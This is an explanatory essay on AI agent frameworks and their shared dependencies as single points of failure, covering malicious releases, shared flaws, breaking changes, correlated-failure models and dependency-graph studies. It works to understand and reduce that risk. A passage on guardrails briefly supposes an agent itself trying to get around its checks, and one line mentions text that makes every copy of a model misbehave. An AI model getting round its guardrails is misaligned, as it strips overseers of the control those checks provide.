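# Agent frameworks and orchestration libraries as a single point of failure for deployed AI

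## What an agent framework does and how it can fail many deployments at once

An agent framework is a software package that developers use to build AI agents. An agent is a program in which a large language model chooses a series of actions, such as looking up a record, sending a message or running code. The result of each action goes back to the model before it chooses the next one. The model only produces text, so the framework supplies a loop that calls the model repeatedly, code that turns its text into actions, a memory of the conversation and, where several agents work together, the coordination between them.

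*ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 51 popular agent frameworks for Python alone, with LangChain first by monthly downloads. But different frameworks can depend on the same packages. The release page for *litellm 1.110.4* (BerriAI, 2026), a package that connects programs to language models, lists both Google's agent framework and OpenAI's among its adopters. A fault in a shared package like this could reach some users of both. Organisations with nothing else in common, such as a shop and a hospital, could then lose their agents, or lose control of them, for the same reason and perhaps on the same day.

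### One request, step by step

An online shop might have a customer-service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. Its developers could build the agent with LangChain and connect it to models through LiteLLM, a gateway library that gives one interface to many model providers. LangChain's documentation describes a ready-made connection between the two.

A customer writes that a pair of headphones arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's application passes the message and a conversation identifier to the framework. It can also pass data for this run alone; LangChain's examples are a user ID, API keys and feature flags. An API key is a secret string that an outside service uses to identify the caller and determine whom to bill, so the framework may hold secrets from the first call.

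The framework now loads the saved conversation and assembles the model's input: the shop's standing instructions, the earlier messages, the new one, and a description of each available tool. According to LangChain's *Agents* page, this work runs on LangGraph, the company's orchestration library, which moves the agent from one step to the next. Developers can add code, known as middleware, to the loop. In one of the page's examples, middleware gives administrators every tool, withholds deletion from editors, and limits viewers to read-only tools. At this point the framework has access to the whole conversation and the shop's instructions.

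Next, a small connecting package, langchain-litellm, passes the bundle to LiteLLM. This gateway library looks up the provider's key, translates the request into the format the provider expects, and sends it. In the examples on LiteLLM's *Getting Started* page, the developer sets the key as an environment variable, which any code in the running program can read. LiteLLM supports more than 100 providers, and a shop that wants a fallback in case one goes down will give it at least two keys. LiteLLM therefore handles every prompt in full, along with the keys through which the shop is billed for model use.

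The provider's computers run the model and send back a reply, which contains a request to run the order-lookup tool with a particular order number. LiteLLM puts the reply into a common format. The framework parses it, matches the tool's name to a function that the shop registered, and runs the function. The function is the shop's own code and uses the shop's database password. The framework adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, and this time the reply contains a request to issue a refund.

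A careful developer will have required human approval here. LangChain offers middleware that pauses the run until a person approves, edits or rejects the action. Once someone approves, the framework runs the refund tool, which uses a key to the shop's payment service. A third call to the model returns a sentence with no tool request, so the loop ends. The framework stores the final state and the application sends the sentence to the customer.

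When the packages in the walk-through work as intended, each touches only the keys and data its own step needs, but nothing enforces this. Ordinary Python packages run in the same process and share its memory, environment variables and privileges. Python does not stop the gateway library from reading the database password, or a small helper package from reading the provider keys. The shop can keep the provider keys out of the agent's process by running LiteLLM as a separate server, which holds those keys and issues each team a "virtual" key with a budget. However, that server then holds the provider keys for every team.

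### The packages behind the agent

Developers get packages like these from a package registry, a public service that stores every release. JavaScript's registry is npm. Python's is PyPI, and developers usually install packages from it with pip. The packages named in the shop's own list are direct dependencies, and other packages that come in because another package needs them are transitive dependencies.

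The shop names only two, langchain and langchain-litellm. For version 1.2.15 of its main package, LangChain (2026) lists three requirements. One of them is langchain-core, and version 1.4.0 of that has nine requirements in turn, according to LangChain (2026). On the other branch, depscope's *langchain-litellm* page shows four dependencies for the connecting package, among them litellm, which names 22 more. Some names recur. Without the repeats, the two packages that the shop chose lead to 31 that it did not, and that count leaves out whatever langgraph and many of the others require. Five of the 31 give an idea of the mixture:

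| Package | Job | Required by | Accepted versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| langchain-core | building blocks that LangChain's packages share | langchain | from 1.2.10, below 2.0.0 |
| langgraph | moves the agent from step to step | langchain | from 1.1.5, below 1.2.0 |
| tenacity | retries calls that fail | langchain-core | from 8.1.0, below 10.0.0, except 8.4.0 |
| openai | connects to OpenAI's models | litellm | from 2.20.0, below 4.0.0 |
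| pydantic | checks that data has the expected form | langchain, langchain-core, litellm | from 2.7.4 (for litellm, from 2.11.0), below 3.0.0 |

Each package has its own maintainers. On PyPI, a maintainer can upload new releases of a project, and an owner can also decide who else may. The connecting package in the shop's agent has one maintainer, Dongare, who also created it (Dongare, 2026, *langchain-litellm*). Socket's *tenacity* page lists two for the retry library. The shop's developers have probably never heard of most of these people, yet each of them can publish code that will run next to the shop's payment key.

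Whether a new release reaches the shop depends on the last column of the table. The Python Packaging User Guide's *install_requires vs requirements files* advises package authors to state the lowest and highest versions they know to work, and not to require one exact version, because that would deny users the benefit of upgrades. When several versions fit, pip installs the latest. This matters for packages that change quickly, such as litellm. Between 4 and 24 November 2026, BerriAI published 18 releases in litellm's 1.108 series alone, while also releasing newer series. A shop that accepts any recent version can install its agent on Monday and again on Thursday and get different code, even if it hasn't changed its own.

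The remedy is version pinning. An application, unlike a package meant for others to build on, can fix every dependency to one exact version. If the shop pins only langchain, tenacity can still change. The *Repeatable Installs* page in pip's documentation describes how to pin transitive dependencies such as tenacity too. A stricter form of pinning also records a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of each file and rejects any download that does not match.

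### One deployment and many

Engineers call a component a single point of failure when its breakdown stops the whole system. For the shop's agent, these include the framework, the order database, and the gateway if it runs as one central server. A failure in most of these affects only the shop. For example, a mistake in the shop's order-lookup function breaks only its own agent.

LangChain is different because the same code also runs in other people's agents, so one fault can cause failures in many of them. A package can be widely used without being essential to a particular agent, or essential to an agent that is its only user. A framework is a single point of failure for deployed AI in general when it is both widely used and essential to the agents that run it.

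Redundancy, the usual protection against local failures, does not protect against a fault in software that every copy shares. The shop might run two copies of its agent in different data centres and configure LiteLLM to switch to a second provider when the first is down. This protects it against a power cut or an outage at the provider. But if both copies run the same faulty release, both fail, and the ability to switch providers does not help if the fault is in LiteLLM itself.

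### Three ways in which a shared package fails its users

A malicious release is a version of a genuine package to which someone has added harmful code, for example after taking over a maintainer's account. This has happened to LiteLLM, among other packages. A malicious release affects anyone who installs it during the exposure window, the time between its upload and its removal. That can include organisations that never decided to update, since an automated system that rebuilds the agent every night from version ranges will fetch the newest release. The harm can begin at installation or when the program first loads the package, and in the shop's case the code could copy every key the process holds. Updating during the window is therefore a mistake, and a shop that stays pinned to an earlier version is unaffected. Moving to a clean version afterwards removes the harmful code, but the shop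 also has to replace any stolen keys. Checking hashes catches a file that differs from the one the shop recorded, but the check passes if the shop recorded the hash of the malicious release.

A shared flaw is an unintended vulnerability in a package. Every deployment that runs an affected version has the flaw from the day of installation, often for months before anyone finds out. The danger tends to rise when the flaw becomes public, because attackers learn of it at the same time as users. Updating to a repaired version helps, but pinning a deployment to an affected version keeps the flaw in place.

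It is harder to say how many deployments a given flaw endangers. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and programs. The applications named 6,089 library versions directly, and those brought in another 2,773 libraries. The researchers gathered 1,229 vulnerability records for this collection from a public database. Each record documents a flaw in a library, but an outsider may not be able to exploit that flaw in a particular application, which may never call the faulty function. Programs shared on Hugging Face also may not resemble what companies run in production.

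The remaining possibility is a breaking change, a new release that no longer works with the software built on it. The retry library tenacity is a small example. In June 2024, a user commenting on a code change by hasier (2024) reported that a folder was missing from the downloaded package, and the release notes for version 8.4.1 confirm that 8.4.0 was released without part of its code. A month later, Goirand (2024) reported in *Tenacity 8.4.2 breaking at least 4 OpenStack projects* that another release had broken four components of OpenStack, a widely used system for running data centres. Someone had already uploaded that release to the development branch of the Linux distribution Debian, so the packages there were broken too. Version 8.5.0 fixed the problem. Almost two years later, LangChain's list of requirements still excludes 8.4.0 by number, though this does not prove that any LangChain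 agent failed.

A breaking change affects those who install the new version. They usually notice at once because the program stops with an error, but sometimes it keeps running and behaves differently. Pinning the earlier version avoids the problem until a repaired release appears. Pinning does not help when a package or version is withdrawn from the registry, because the pinned version is no longer there. Agents already running continue to work, but nobody can install or rebuild one from the registry. Checking hashes does not help with availability either, as pip's documentation notes. Operators can still install from a local copy of the packages if they made one before the withdrawal.

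So no single rule for updates can keep the shop safe. Waiting protects it from malicious releases and breaking changes but leaves it exposed to known flaws for longer, and updating promptly does the opposite. Version ranges involve the same tradeoff, because an upper limit that protects users from an unknown new version can also block upgrades. In the forum thread *LangChain VoyageAI Dependency Conflict*, a user had LangChain 1.0 or later, but a package connecting it to another company's models required a version below 1.0. A Python environment normally holds only one version of each package, so the two could not be installed together. A later release of the connecting package removed the limit.

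### Why a framework is not an ordinary package

All of this applies to any popular package. Malicious code in tenacity, a retry library, could read the shop's keys about as easily as malicious code in LangChain, since both run in the same process. The difference between a framework and a small utility matters more when the fault is accidental, because a retry library decides how often to repeat a call, while a framework takes in text from customers, documents and web pages, passes it to a model, and converts the answer into actions with the shop's authority. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists web browsers, code interpreters, file systems and payment services among the tools that agents can call. An error in how a framework parses a reply, or in which tools it makes available to whom, can cause the shop to issue a refund by mistake.

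A framework also routinely handles credentials, so a flaw that only leaks data from memory or logs is more likely to expose something valuable. Its defaults apply to every deployment whose developers don't change them. For example, LangChain's standard agent stops after 9,999 steps if nothing else ends the run. The documentation recommends a lower limit for production, but all deployments that keep the default have the same limit, and a release that changed it would change it for all of them.

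Frameworks also provide guardrails, which are checks that can block an agent's inputs, outputs or actions, or hold them for approval. LangChain argues for putting these checks in middleware because some policies have to hold whatever the model does, and an instruction in the prompt cannot ensure that. This is a good argument against relying on prompts, but using middleware also means that the refund approval in the shop's agent arrives in the same releases as the code that issues the refund, and runs in the same process. A bad release can therefore both remove the check and misuse the tool.

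Estimates of how likely such failures are, and how far they would spread, rely on several kinds of evidence. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate how a shared cause changes the odds of many simultaneous failures, given assumptions about who uses what. They can test part of those assumptions with registry data, which show which packages depend on which. Registries do not record what runs in production, so researchers have had to ask the people who build agents. Incident reports document the damage from particular bad releases, but only those that somebody noticed. Vulnerability records cover flaws and the time until a fix, and experiments on guardrails can show whether a check still works when an attacker, or the agent itself, tries to get around it.

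## Models of correlated failure

The best-known argument against shared software, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), predates AI agents by two decades. It concerns Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The paper argues that because nearly all computers ran Windows, nearly all had the same vulnerabilities, and an attack that worked on one would work on most of the others. Its examples include Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine). A patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited had been available for six months when the worm struck, but many computers still lacked it.

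Redundancy does not help against a weakness that every copy shares, so Geer and colleagues recommended diversification. They also proposed that no operating system have more than half of the installed base in a government or critical industry, a cap they thought would end the danger of monoculture there.

A worm needs both a shared weakness and a way to spread. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) calls risks "systematic" if they affect many firms at once because the firms use the same software, and "systemic" if the damage spreads from firm to firm by contagion. A bad release of an agent framework can do damage without contagion, because the package registry delivers it to everyone who requests the newest version. In this respect the agent case is simpler than the one Geer and colleagues had in mind, because it needs only a common cause and deployments that depend on it. Contagion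 is still possible, for example if a malicious release steals the passwords of other packages' maintainers.

### One framework or ten

Suppose that 1,000 organisations each run one agent, that each agent's framework has a 2% chance of failing per year, and that a framework's failure stops every agent that uses it. The expected number of agent failures is then 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 a year, however many frameworks there are.

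If all the organisations use the same framework, all 1,000 agents fail in one year out of 50 on average, and none fail in the other years. The average is 20 failures a year, but the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is 1,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 140.

If the organisations are instead divided equally among ten frameworks that fail independently, each with the same 2% chance, one framework's failure stops 100 agents, a tenth as many as before. The standard deviation falls to 100 × √(10 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 44, and a year in which all ten fail is practically impossible. However, the chance that at least one framework fails rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

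There is a general formula behind these figures. If N deployments each fail with probability p, and r is the average correlation between the failures of any two of them, the variance of the number of failures (the standard deviation squared) is

N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Because N − 1 multiplies r, a weak correlation has a large effect on a large population. If all 1,000 agents failed independently, the standard deviation would be 4.4. A correlation of 0.01, which no single organisation could notice, raises it to 14.7. With ten frameworks, r is about 0.1, since about one pair of agents in ten shares a framework.

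The example also casts some doubt on the 50% cap. With two frameworks of equal size, all 1,000 agents fail only if both frameworks fail in the same year, which has a 1 in 2,500 chance. But the chance of losing at least half of the agents rises from 2% to about 4%. If losing 500 agents is nearly as bad as losing 1,000, the cap increases the expected harm.

All of this assumes that the frameworks fail independently. *On the Effects of Diversity on Intrusion Tolerance*, by Bessani, Obelheiro and colleagues, studies systems designed to keep working after an attacker has taken over some of their parts, and notes that the security gains of such systems depend directly on this assumption. Agent frameworks violate it when they depend on the same packages.

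If ten frameworks all depend on one library, and that library has a 1% chance per year of a fault that stops everything built on it, the chance that all ten fail together is 1% a year, or nearly 10% over a decade.

| Arrangement | Expected failures per year | Standard deviation | Chance of any failure | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One framework | 20 | 140 | 2% | 2% |
| Two frameworks | 20 | 99 | 4% | 0.04% |
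| Ten frameworks | 20 | 44 | 18% | practically zero |
| One framework, with the library | 30 | 170 | 3% | 3% |
| Ten frameworks, all with the library | 30 | 107 | 19% | 1% |

Having ten frameworks still helps, since a single framework on top of the library would have a 3% chance of total failure. But more frameworks would help little. Even if each of the 1,000 organisations wrote its own framework on top of the library, the standard deviation would only fall from 107 to 98, and the chance of total failure would stay at 1%. Lowering that chance requires making the library safer or replacing it in some of the frameworks. *Software diversity for improved network security* (2017) accounts for the possibility that different products share vulnerabilities in its method for deciding which software to install where on a network.

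### How many deployments a bad release reaches

The example also assumes that a framework's failure stops every agent that uses it, which is usually too pessimistic. In 2010, Schneier's *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* criticised a similar assumption in the 2003 report, which he had co-written. His evidence was the Storm worm, which affected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most 1%. Two computers with the same operating system are much less alike than two potatoes of the same variety, because they may have different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches.

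Agents built on the same framework differ in these ways too. For a malicious release, the differences fit into a simple formula:

affected deployments = all deployments × share using the package × share installing the bad release during the exposure window × share in which it takes effect

The last factor is below 1 because some deployments install a release but never load the harmful part, or run it where it cannot send anything out. Suppose 40% of 10,000 deployments use the package. If 5% of those install the bad release during the window, and it takes effect in half of them, it affects 10,000 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 100 deployments, or 1% of the total. Version pinning reduces the share that installs the release, and a longer window increases it.

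For a shared flaw, the third factor is the share of users running an affected version. This can be close to 1, because the flaw may have been in every release for months. Differences between deployments then protect users only through the last factor, for example when an agent never calls the faulty function. So Schneier's point is a good reason to expect a malicious release to affect only a small fraction of a package's users, but a weaker reason to expect the same of an old flaw.

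The formula is exact only if each share is measured among the deployments that remain after the previous step. If the estimates come from different groups, the product can be badly wrong. Suppose that half of the 4,000 users in the example rebuild their agents automatically. Of these, 10% install the bad release, and it takes effect in 90% of those deployments because the rebuilding machines hold many keys. The other half never install it in time, and it would take effect in only 10% of their deployments. The averages across all users are still 5% and 50%, which again gives 100 affected deployments, but the true number is 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 180.

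Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, found a similar error in a formula for the expected harm from one agent. The formula multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how much the agent can reach. In their simulation, an attack worsens all three at once. Multiplying the averages gave an expected financial loss of $838 per session, while the true figure was $1,775. The dollar amounts depend on parameters chosen for illustration, but multiplying averages would underestimate the loss wherever the factors rise together.

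### The case for standardising on one package

Diversity also costs money. Schneier gives the example of an IT department that runs half its machines on Windows and half on Linux. It would need more staff and expertise, though not twice as much, because some of the work overlaps. A single system secured by experts can be much safer than two systems run by less expert administrators. Dave Aucsmith made a similar argument about airlines in his reply to Geer in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003). An airline standardises its fleet, despite the risk that a design defect will ground one type of aircraft, because this makes its planes cheaper to buy, operate and maintain.

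A company that wants to run its customer-service agent on two frameworks has to write and test much of it twice, learn two sets of defaults, and follow two streams of security announcements. If its developers know one framework well and the other badly, the version built on the less familiar framework may be more likely to leak secrets such as a payment key.

In the 1,000-agent example, every framework had the same 2% chance of failure, but small projects often have fewer people to review changes and may fail more often. If each of the ten frameworks had a 4% chance, the expected number of agent failures would double to 40 a year, and at least one framework would fail in about a third of all years. The standard deviation would be 62, compared with 140 for a single framework with a 2% chance. Standardising on that single framework would therefore halve the average number of agent failures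 but make the worst years more severe.

Attackers have the opposite effect, because a popular package is a better target. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the risk from a shared system rises with the number of agents that use it if the attacker's reward grows with that number while the cost of the attack stays the same. If, as an extreme case, a framework's chance of failure were proportional to its number of users, each of the ten small frameworks would have a 0.2% chance, and expected failures would fall from 20 a year to 2. I would not expect this for breaking changes, because they are accidents and popularity gives no one a reason to cause them. The balance between popularity and quality is therefore probably different for malicious releases than for accidents.

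Schneier also objected that two options are little better than one, and that a mixed network may even be less secure because an attacker can get in through any of its parts. This is right for a single organisation in which a break-in anywhere gives access to everything else. If one company ran all ten frameworks on the same network, an attacker who wanted its customer database might need only one of them to fail, and the chance of that is 18%, compared with 2% for a single framework. But the objection does not apply across 1,000 separate organisations, where breaking into one does not give access to the others.

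But these separate organisations have little reason to diversify. In the example, each has a 2% chance of failure whether it uses the same framework as everyone else or a rare one. Diversity benefits those who depend on many of the agents at once, such as an insurer or a government, while the burden falls on whoever gives up the popular package. Schneier concluded that monoculture is dangerous, but that protecting the software already in use matters more.

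### Repair time and when diversification pays

An organisation that runs many agents has a reason to diversify, because it also has to repair them. *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management* (Chen, Kataria and Krishnan, 2011) uses a queuing model in which computers on a firm's network that have failed because of an attack wait for repair when they fail faster than staff can fix them. When many computers have the same vulnerability, they fail together, and repairs take longer.

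Agents that fail together can lose more work than the same number failing separately, because some must wait for repair. Suppose a firm's team can repair one agent a day. If ten agents fail on widely separated days, each is out of use for one day, and the firm loses ten agent-days of work. If all ten fail on the same morning, the team finishes repairing the first that day and the last on the tenth day, so the firm loses 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 agent-days. In general, n simultaneous failures lose n × (n + 1) / 2 agent-days, so doubling a large n almost quadruples the loss.

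This makes software different from an investment portfolio. Diversifying a portfolio reduces the variation in losses but not the expected loss, so it appeals only to people who dislike risk. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, an earlier version of the same study, found that a firm with uniform software has a higher expected loss than one with diverse software. Diversification can therefore make sense even for a firm that cares only about its average loss, provided it costs less than the downtime it prevents.

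Chen and colleagues worked out when a firm benefits from mixing two software products. Suppose both products attract equally many attacks, and one in five of the attacks on either also works on the other. Out of every nine attacks, four then affect only the first product, four affect only the second, and one affects both. As the overlap grows, failures become more correlated and mixing the products helps less. If every attack works on both, mixing doesn't help at all. Mixing agent frameworks likewise doesn't help against attacks on a library that all of them share.

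The other condition is that the two products attract attacks at comparable rates. In that case, any firm that dislikes risk will prefer the mixture, if we ignore maintenance costs. If one product attracts far more attacks than the other, the firm may do better running only the safer one. The firm can also spend money on preventing attacks or on more repair teams. With ten teams instead of one, the ten agents that failed on the same morning would all be working again by the evening, and the extra loss would disappear.

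The model fits a single company with many agents better than it fits 1,000 organisations with one agent each, because those organisations do not all wait for the same repair staff. A shared fault can be quicker to repair than many separate ones, because the maintainers write one corrected release and everyone installs it. But if a malicious release steals keys, each organisation has to find out for itself what the code took and replace the keys, and it may be competing with all the others for outside help.

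### Agents that share a model

Besides giving a formula for a single agent, Nagaraj and Lee analyse a fleet of agents that call the same language model. Each agent's harm has two parts: a random part that is independent of the other agents, and a shock that hits the whole fleet at once, such as a bad update to the language model or a text that makes every copy of it misbehave. As the fleet grows, the independent parts average out, but the shared shock remains.

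In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, an agent operating alone needed $2,245 of protection to cover its recoverable financial losses in 99% of cases. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, losses averaged out and the figure fell to $153 per agent. For 256 agents with the same language model, it was $782 per agent, about five times as much as in the independent fleet but only about a third as much as for an agent on its own. Nagaraj and Lee's claim that a monoculture gets no credit for diversification is strictly true only of failures that coincide perfectly.

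They also proved that enlarging the fleet cannot reduce the average harm per agent in the worst outcomes below a floor. In their example, the shock has a 3% chance of occurring and does 1 unit of harm to each agent, while bad luck does 0.15 units on average. The expected harm is therefore 0.18 units per agent, but the average over the worst 5% of outcomes approaches 0.75 units per agent as the fleet grows. The library under the ten frameworks had the same effect, since adding more frameworks could not bring the chance of total failure below 1%.

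A shared framework is only analogous to a shared language model. Nagaraj and Lee count a poisoned dependency as a common shock only if it hits the whole fleet at a moment set from outside. But organisations install new framework releases at different times or not at all, and those that pinned an earlier version are not affected. The remedies also differ, because Nagaraj and Lee want to limit dependence on any single language model, and agents that call ten different models can still do so through the same gateway library. The theorem would apply to frameworks if someone measured how often they fail and what share of deployments each failure reaches. Nagaraj and Lee call this kind of measurement the central open problem for their own model.

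*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends monoculture in automated decisions, considering the case where all employers rank job applicants with the same algorithm. Critics fear that anyone the algorithm ranks low will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs does not depend on the algorithm. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one person is left without a job whether the firms use the same ranking or different ones. Another objection is that several algorithms contain more information about the candidates than one does. Hedden and Raghavan take this more seriously but do not think it decisive, since employers might be able to combine the algorithms into one.

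Hedden and Raghavan's answer to the critics of monoculture does not carry over to outages, because it relies on a fixed number of jobs. An applicant whom a firm rejects leaves the place free for someone else, but when a shop's agent fails, no other agent is spared. Hedden and Raghavan warn against a quick analogy between algorithms and crops, yet they accept in a footnote that similar analogies hold in computer security. In favour of monoculture, they argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when every hiring decision comes from the same algorithm. This argument does seem relevant to frameworks, because the users of a very popular framework may find its flaws sooner, and a single corrected release can then repair all of their agents.

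## Measurements of dependency networks

How far a fault in a package can spread depends partly on which other packages need it. Registries make much of this information public, because packages usually list their requirements. Researchers can combine these lists into a dependency graph, in which an arrow leads from each package to every package it needs.

### Reach and trust in a small graph

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) defines several measures for such a graph. The package reach of a package p, written PR(p), is the set of all packages that depend on p, directly or transitively. The implicitly trusted packages of p are all the packages that p depends on, directly or transitively, and anyone who installs p has to trust them too.

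Two further measures concern people. The implicitly trusted maintainers of p are the accounts that can publish new releases of at least one of its implicitly trusted packages. The maintainer reach of an account m combines the reach of everything that m maintains:

MR(m) = the union of PR(p) over all packages p that m maintains

Suppose that a registry holds only six packages, which four people maintain. The last three columns give the sizes of the sets.

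| Package | Needs directly | Maintainer | Package reach | Trusted packages | Trusted maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| checker | nothing | Ana | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| retrier | nothing | Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| gateway | checker | Ben | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| framework A | gateway | Chloe | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| framework B | checker, retrier | Dina | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| plugin | framework A | Dina | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The gateway and framework B depend on the checker directly, framework A depends on it through the gateway, and the plugin depends on it through framework A. The checker's reach is therefore 4, and so is Ana's. Neither of Ben's packages reaches more than two others, but together they reach framework A, framework B and the plugin, so his account has a reach of 3. Someone who stole Ben's password could do more damage than either package's reach indicates. If Ana also became a maintainer of the gateway, her reach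 would stay at 4, because the checker already reaches everything the gateway does.

The columns for package reach and trusted packages both add up to 8, because every pair of a package and something it depends on adds one to each column. Their averages are therefore always equal, and an average is of little use for identifying single points of failure. Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate this with two six-package graphs, each with an average of 5/6. In one, five packages all depend on the sixth, which has a reach of 5. In the other, no package has a reach above 3, but one has three trusted packages.

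### The npm study

Zimmermann and colleagues applied these measures to npm, using every release up to April 2018. The data covered 676,539 packages, about 5.4 million releases and 199,327 maintainers. Installing an average package meant implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The average package had only 2.8 direct dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011, but those had dependencies of their own, so a small rise in direct dependencies led to a much larger rise in the total.

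The five packages with the greatest reach each affected between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or 20% to 25% of the registry. Zimmermann and colleagues also report that the average package reaches about 230 others and trusts about 80. These two averages must be equal if they cover the same packages, so they probably cover different groups. The discrepancy does not affect the results for individual packages.

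Some maintainer accounts had more influence than any single package. In 2018, 391 maintainers each reached more than 10,000 packages, compared with 59 in 2015. Twenty accounts together reached more than half of npm. The most damaging set of 20 is too hard to compute exactly, so the researchers picked accounts one at a time, each time choosing the one that added the most packages. An attacker who chose accounts better might therefore need fewer than 20.

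But attackers do not need to take over the most influential packages. Event-stream, which an attacker took over later in 2018, reached 5,466 other packages, and 1,165 packages reached at least that many.

Zimmermann and colleagues then estimated how much npm could gain from training and vetting maintainers, for example by confirming their identities and making sure they use two-factor authentication. In the simulation, npm vets the most influential accounts first, and a vetted account no longer counts as a risk. Vetting about 140 accounts halves the number of unvetted maintainers that the average package trusts, from about 40 to 20. Reducing that number below five requires vetting around 600 accounts.

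This also roughly halves the risk if all accounts are equally easy and equally attractive to steal. If each account independently had a 0.1% chance per year of falling to an attacker, the yearly chance of losing at least one would be 3.9% with 40 accounts (1 − 0.999⁴⁰) and 2.0% with 20. If attackers prefer influential accounts, vetting those first would reduce the risk by more than the count suggests. But a vetted maintainer can still make a mistake or lose a password, which the simulation leaves out.

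Npm could also vet the code of new releases, but this takes more work for the same effect, since npm would have to vet the 300 most influential packages to halve the number of unvetted packages that an average package trusts. Reviewing one new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would require reading more than 100,000 changed lines.

### Other registries, and later years

Hafner, Mur and Bernard (2021), in *Node package manager's dependency network robustness*, simulated failures in npm three years later. When a package failed, so did everything that depended on it. One package's failure brought down 29.7% of the network, and the failure of 12 heavily used packages brought down 60%. These percentages refer to the 782,332 packages in the largest connected part of npm, and correspond to about 13% and 27% of all 1.74 million packages in the registry.

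This confirms that a few packages could affect much of npm, but the trend looks less alarming than in the earlier study. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the reach of influential packages had kept growing until 2018. Hafner and colleagues measured reach as a share of the network, averaged over the 100 most important packages, and found it had been falling since 2015. Both can be right, because a package can gain dependents while the registry grows even faster. Share is the better measure of how much would fail at once.

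The figure of 79 trusted packages does not carry over to Python. *Security Issues in Language-based Sofware Ecosystems* (Vaidya, De Carli and colleagues, 2019) compared npm with PyPI around the end of 2018, excluding packages with no links to others. The average npm package depended on 86.55 packages in total, and the average PyPI package on 7.33. The longest dependency chain averaged 4.39 steps on npm and 1.71 on PyPI. The Python figures are approximate because the researchers had to read each package's installation script, which can change the list of requirements when it runs.

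Downloads were more concentrated on PyPI, where the 20 most popular packages accounted for 33% of the total, compared with nearly 6% on npm. So a Python project typically relied on far fewer packages, but projects were more likely to use the same ones. Agent software seems to need more packages than was usual in 2018, since the online shop's two direct dependencies brought in at least 31 others.

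*Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman, 2025) found that 99.81% of about 1.4 million Java libraries and releases belonged to one connected network. This is weak evidence of how connected Java software is, because the researchers built their sample by starting from the 5,000 libraries with the most dependents and following the links outward, so it was almost certain to be connected. Their count of dependents over the whole registry is more informative. As on npm, a few libraries are used by very many others and most are used by hardly any.

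The most central Java libraries in the dependency graph included JUnit and Hamcrest, which developers use to test programs but usually leave out of the finished software. A flaw in a testing tool may therefore never affect the software's users, although a malicious release could steal a developer's passwords.

Packages can also fail together because they share developers. *Modeling Interconnected Social and Technical Risks in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Schueller and Wachs, 2022) identified each library's most active developer for the 100 most downloaded libraries in the programming language Rust and found only 59 different people. Schueller and Wachs then simulated developers leaving, with a library more likely to fail as it loses developers and as the libraries it needs fail. Among the 1,000 libraries with the most dependents, the resulting measure of importance had a correlation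 of only about 0.54 with the number of direct and transitive dependents, so counting dependents alone would miss some of the libraries that matter most when a developer leaves.

### Links between agent frameworks

Huang and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to agent frameworks. They compared the declared requirements of each of the 51 Python frameworks in ADK Arena with the packages that its source code loads. They found 54 links from one framework to another, excluding those that occur only in tests and examples. LangChain has the most incoming links, from 14 other frameworks, followed by LlamaIndex with ten. Eighteen frameworks have no links.

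Of the 54 links, 40 (74%) are undeclared, meaning that one framework's code loads another that is missing from its list of requirements. Eight are declared but unused, and six are both declared and used. Huang and colleagues regard the undeclared links as a hidden risk, which is reasonable for breaking changes, because without a version limit users get no warning when the two frameworks stop working together. But pip does not install a package that nobody has declared. Unless users install the second framework themselves, a malicious release of it cannot reach them through an undeclared link, and the feature that needs it stops with an error.

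The count of 14 frameworks linked to LangChain overstates its reach. Five of them both declare LangChain as a dependency and use its code, and of those five only LangGraph is popular. The other four each had at most about 2,300 downloads a month. All ten links to LlamaIndex are undeclared.

General-purpose packages are a more important shared cause of failure. Of the 51 frameworks, 38 require pydantic, which checks the form of data. OpenAI's package is required by 24, the web library requests by 23, and pyyaml, which reads configuration files, by 22. Pydantic is thus in nearly the same position as the library underneath the ten frameworks in the earlier example. Choosing a less popular framework offers little protection against a fault in pydantic, because about three in four frameworks use it.

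According to Huang and colleagues, a breaking change in pydantic would spread to three quarters of the 51 frameworks. This is an upper bound, because some frameworks limit which versions they accept. LangChain, for example, accepts only versions below 3.0.0, so a breaking change in version 3 would not reach new installations of its current release. Of the 1,223 dependency specifications in the frameworks, 35.0% named one exact version, 39.5% set a limit that still allowed more than one version, and 25.5% had no limit.

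A count for a single package gives a less cautious picture. After two malicious releases of LiteLLM, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* examined the 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly:

| Accepted versions of LiteLLM | Packages | Share | Bad releases allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| any version | 283 | 12% | yes |
| a lower limit only | 1,388 | 59% | yes |
| an upper limit above the bad releases | 383 | 16% | yes |
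| an upper limit below the bad releases | 74 | 3% | no |
| one exact, safe version | 209 | 9% | no |

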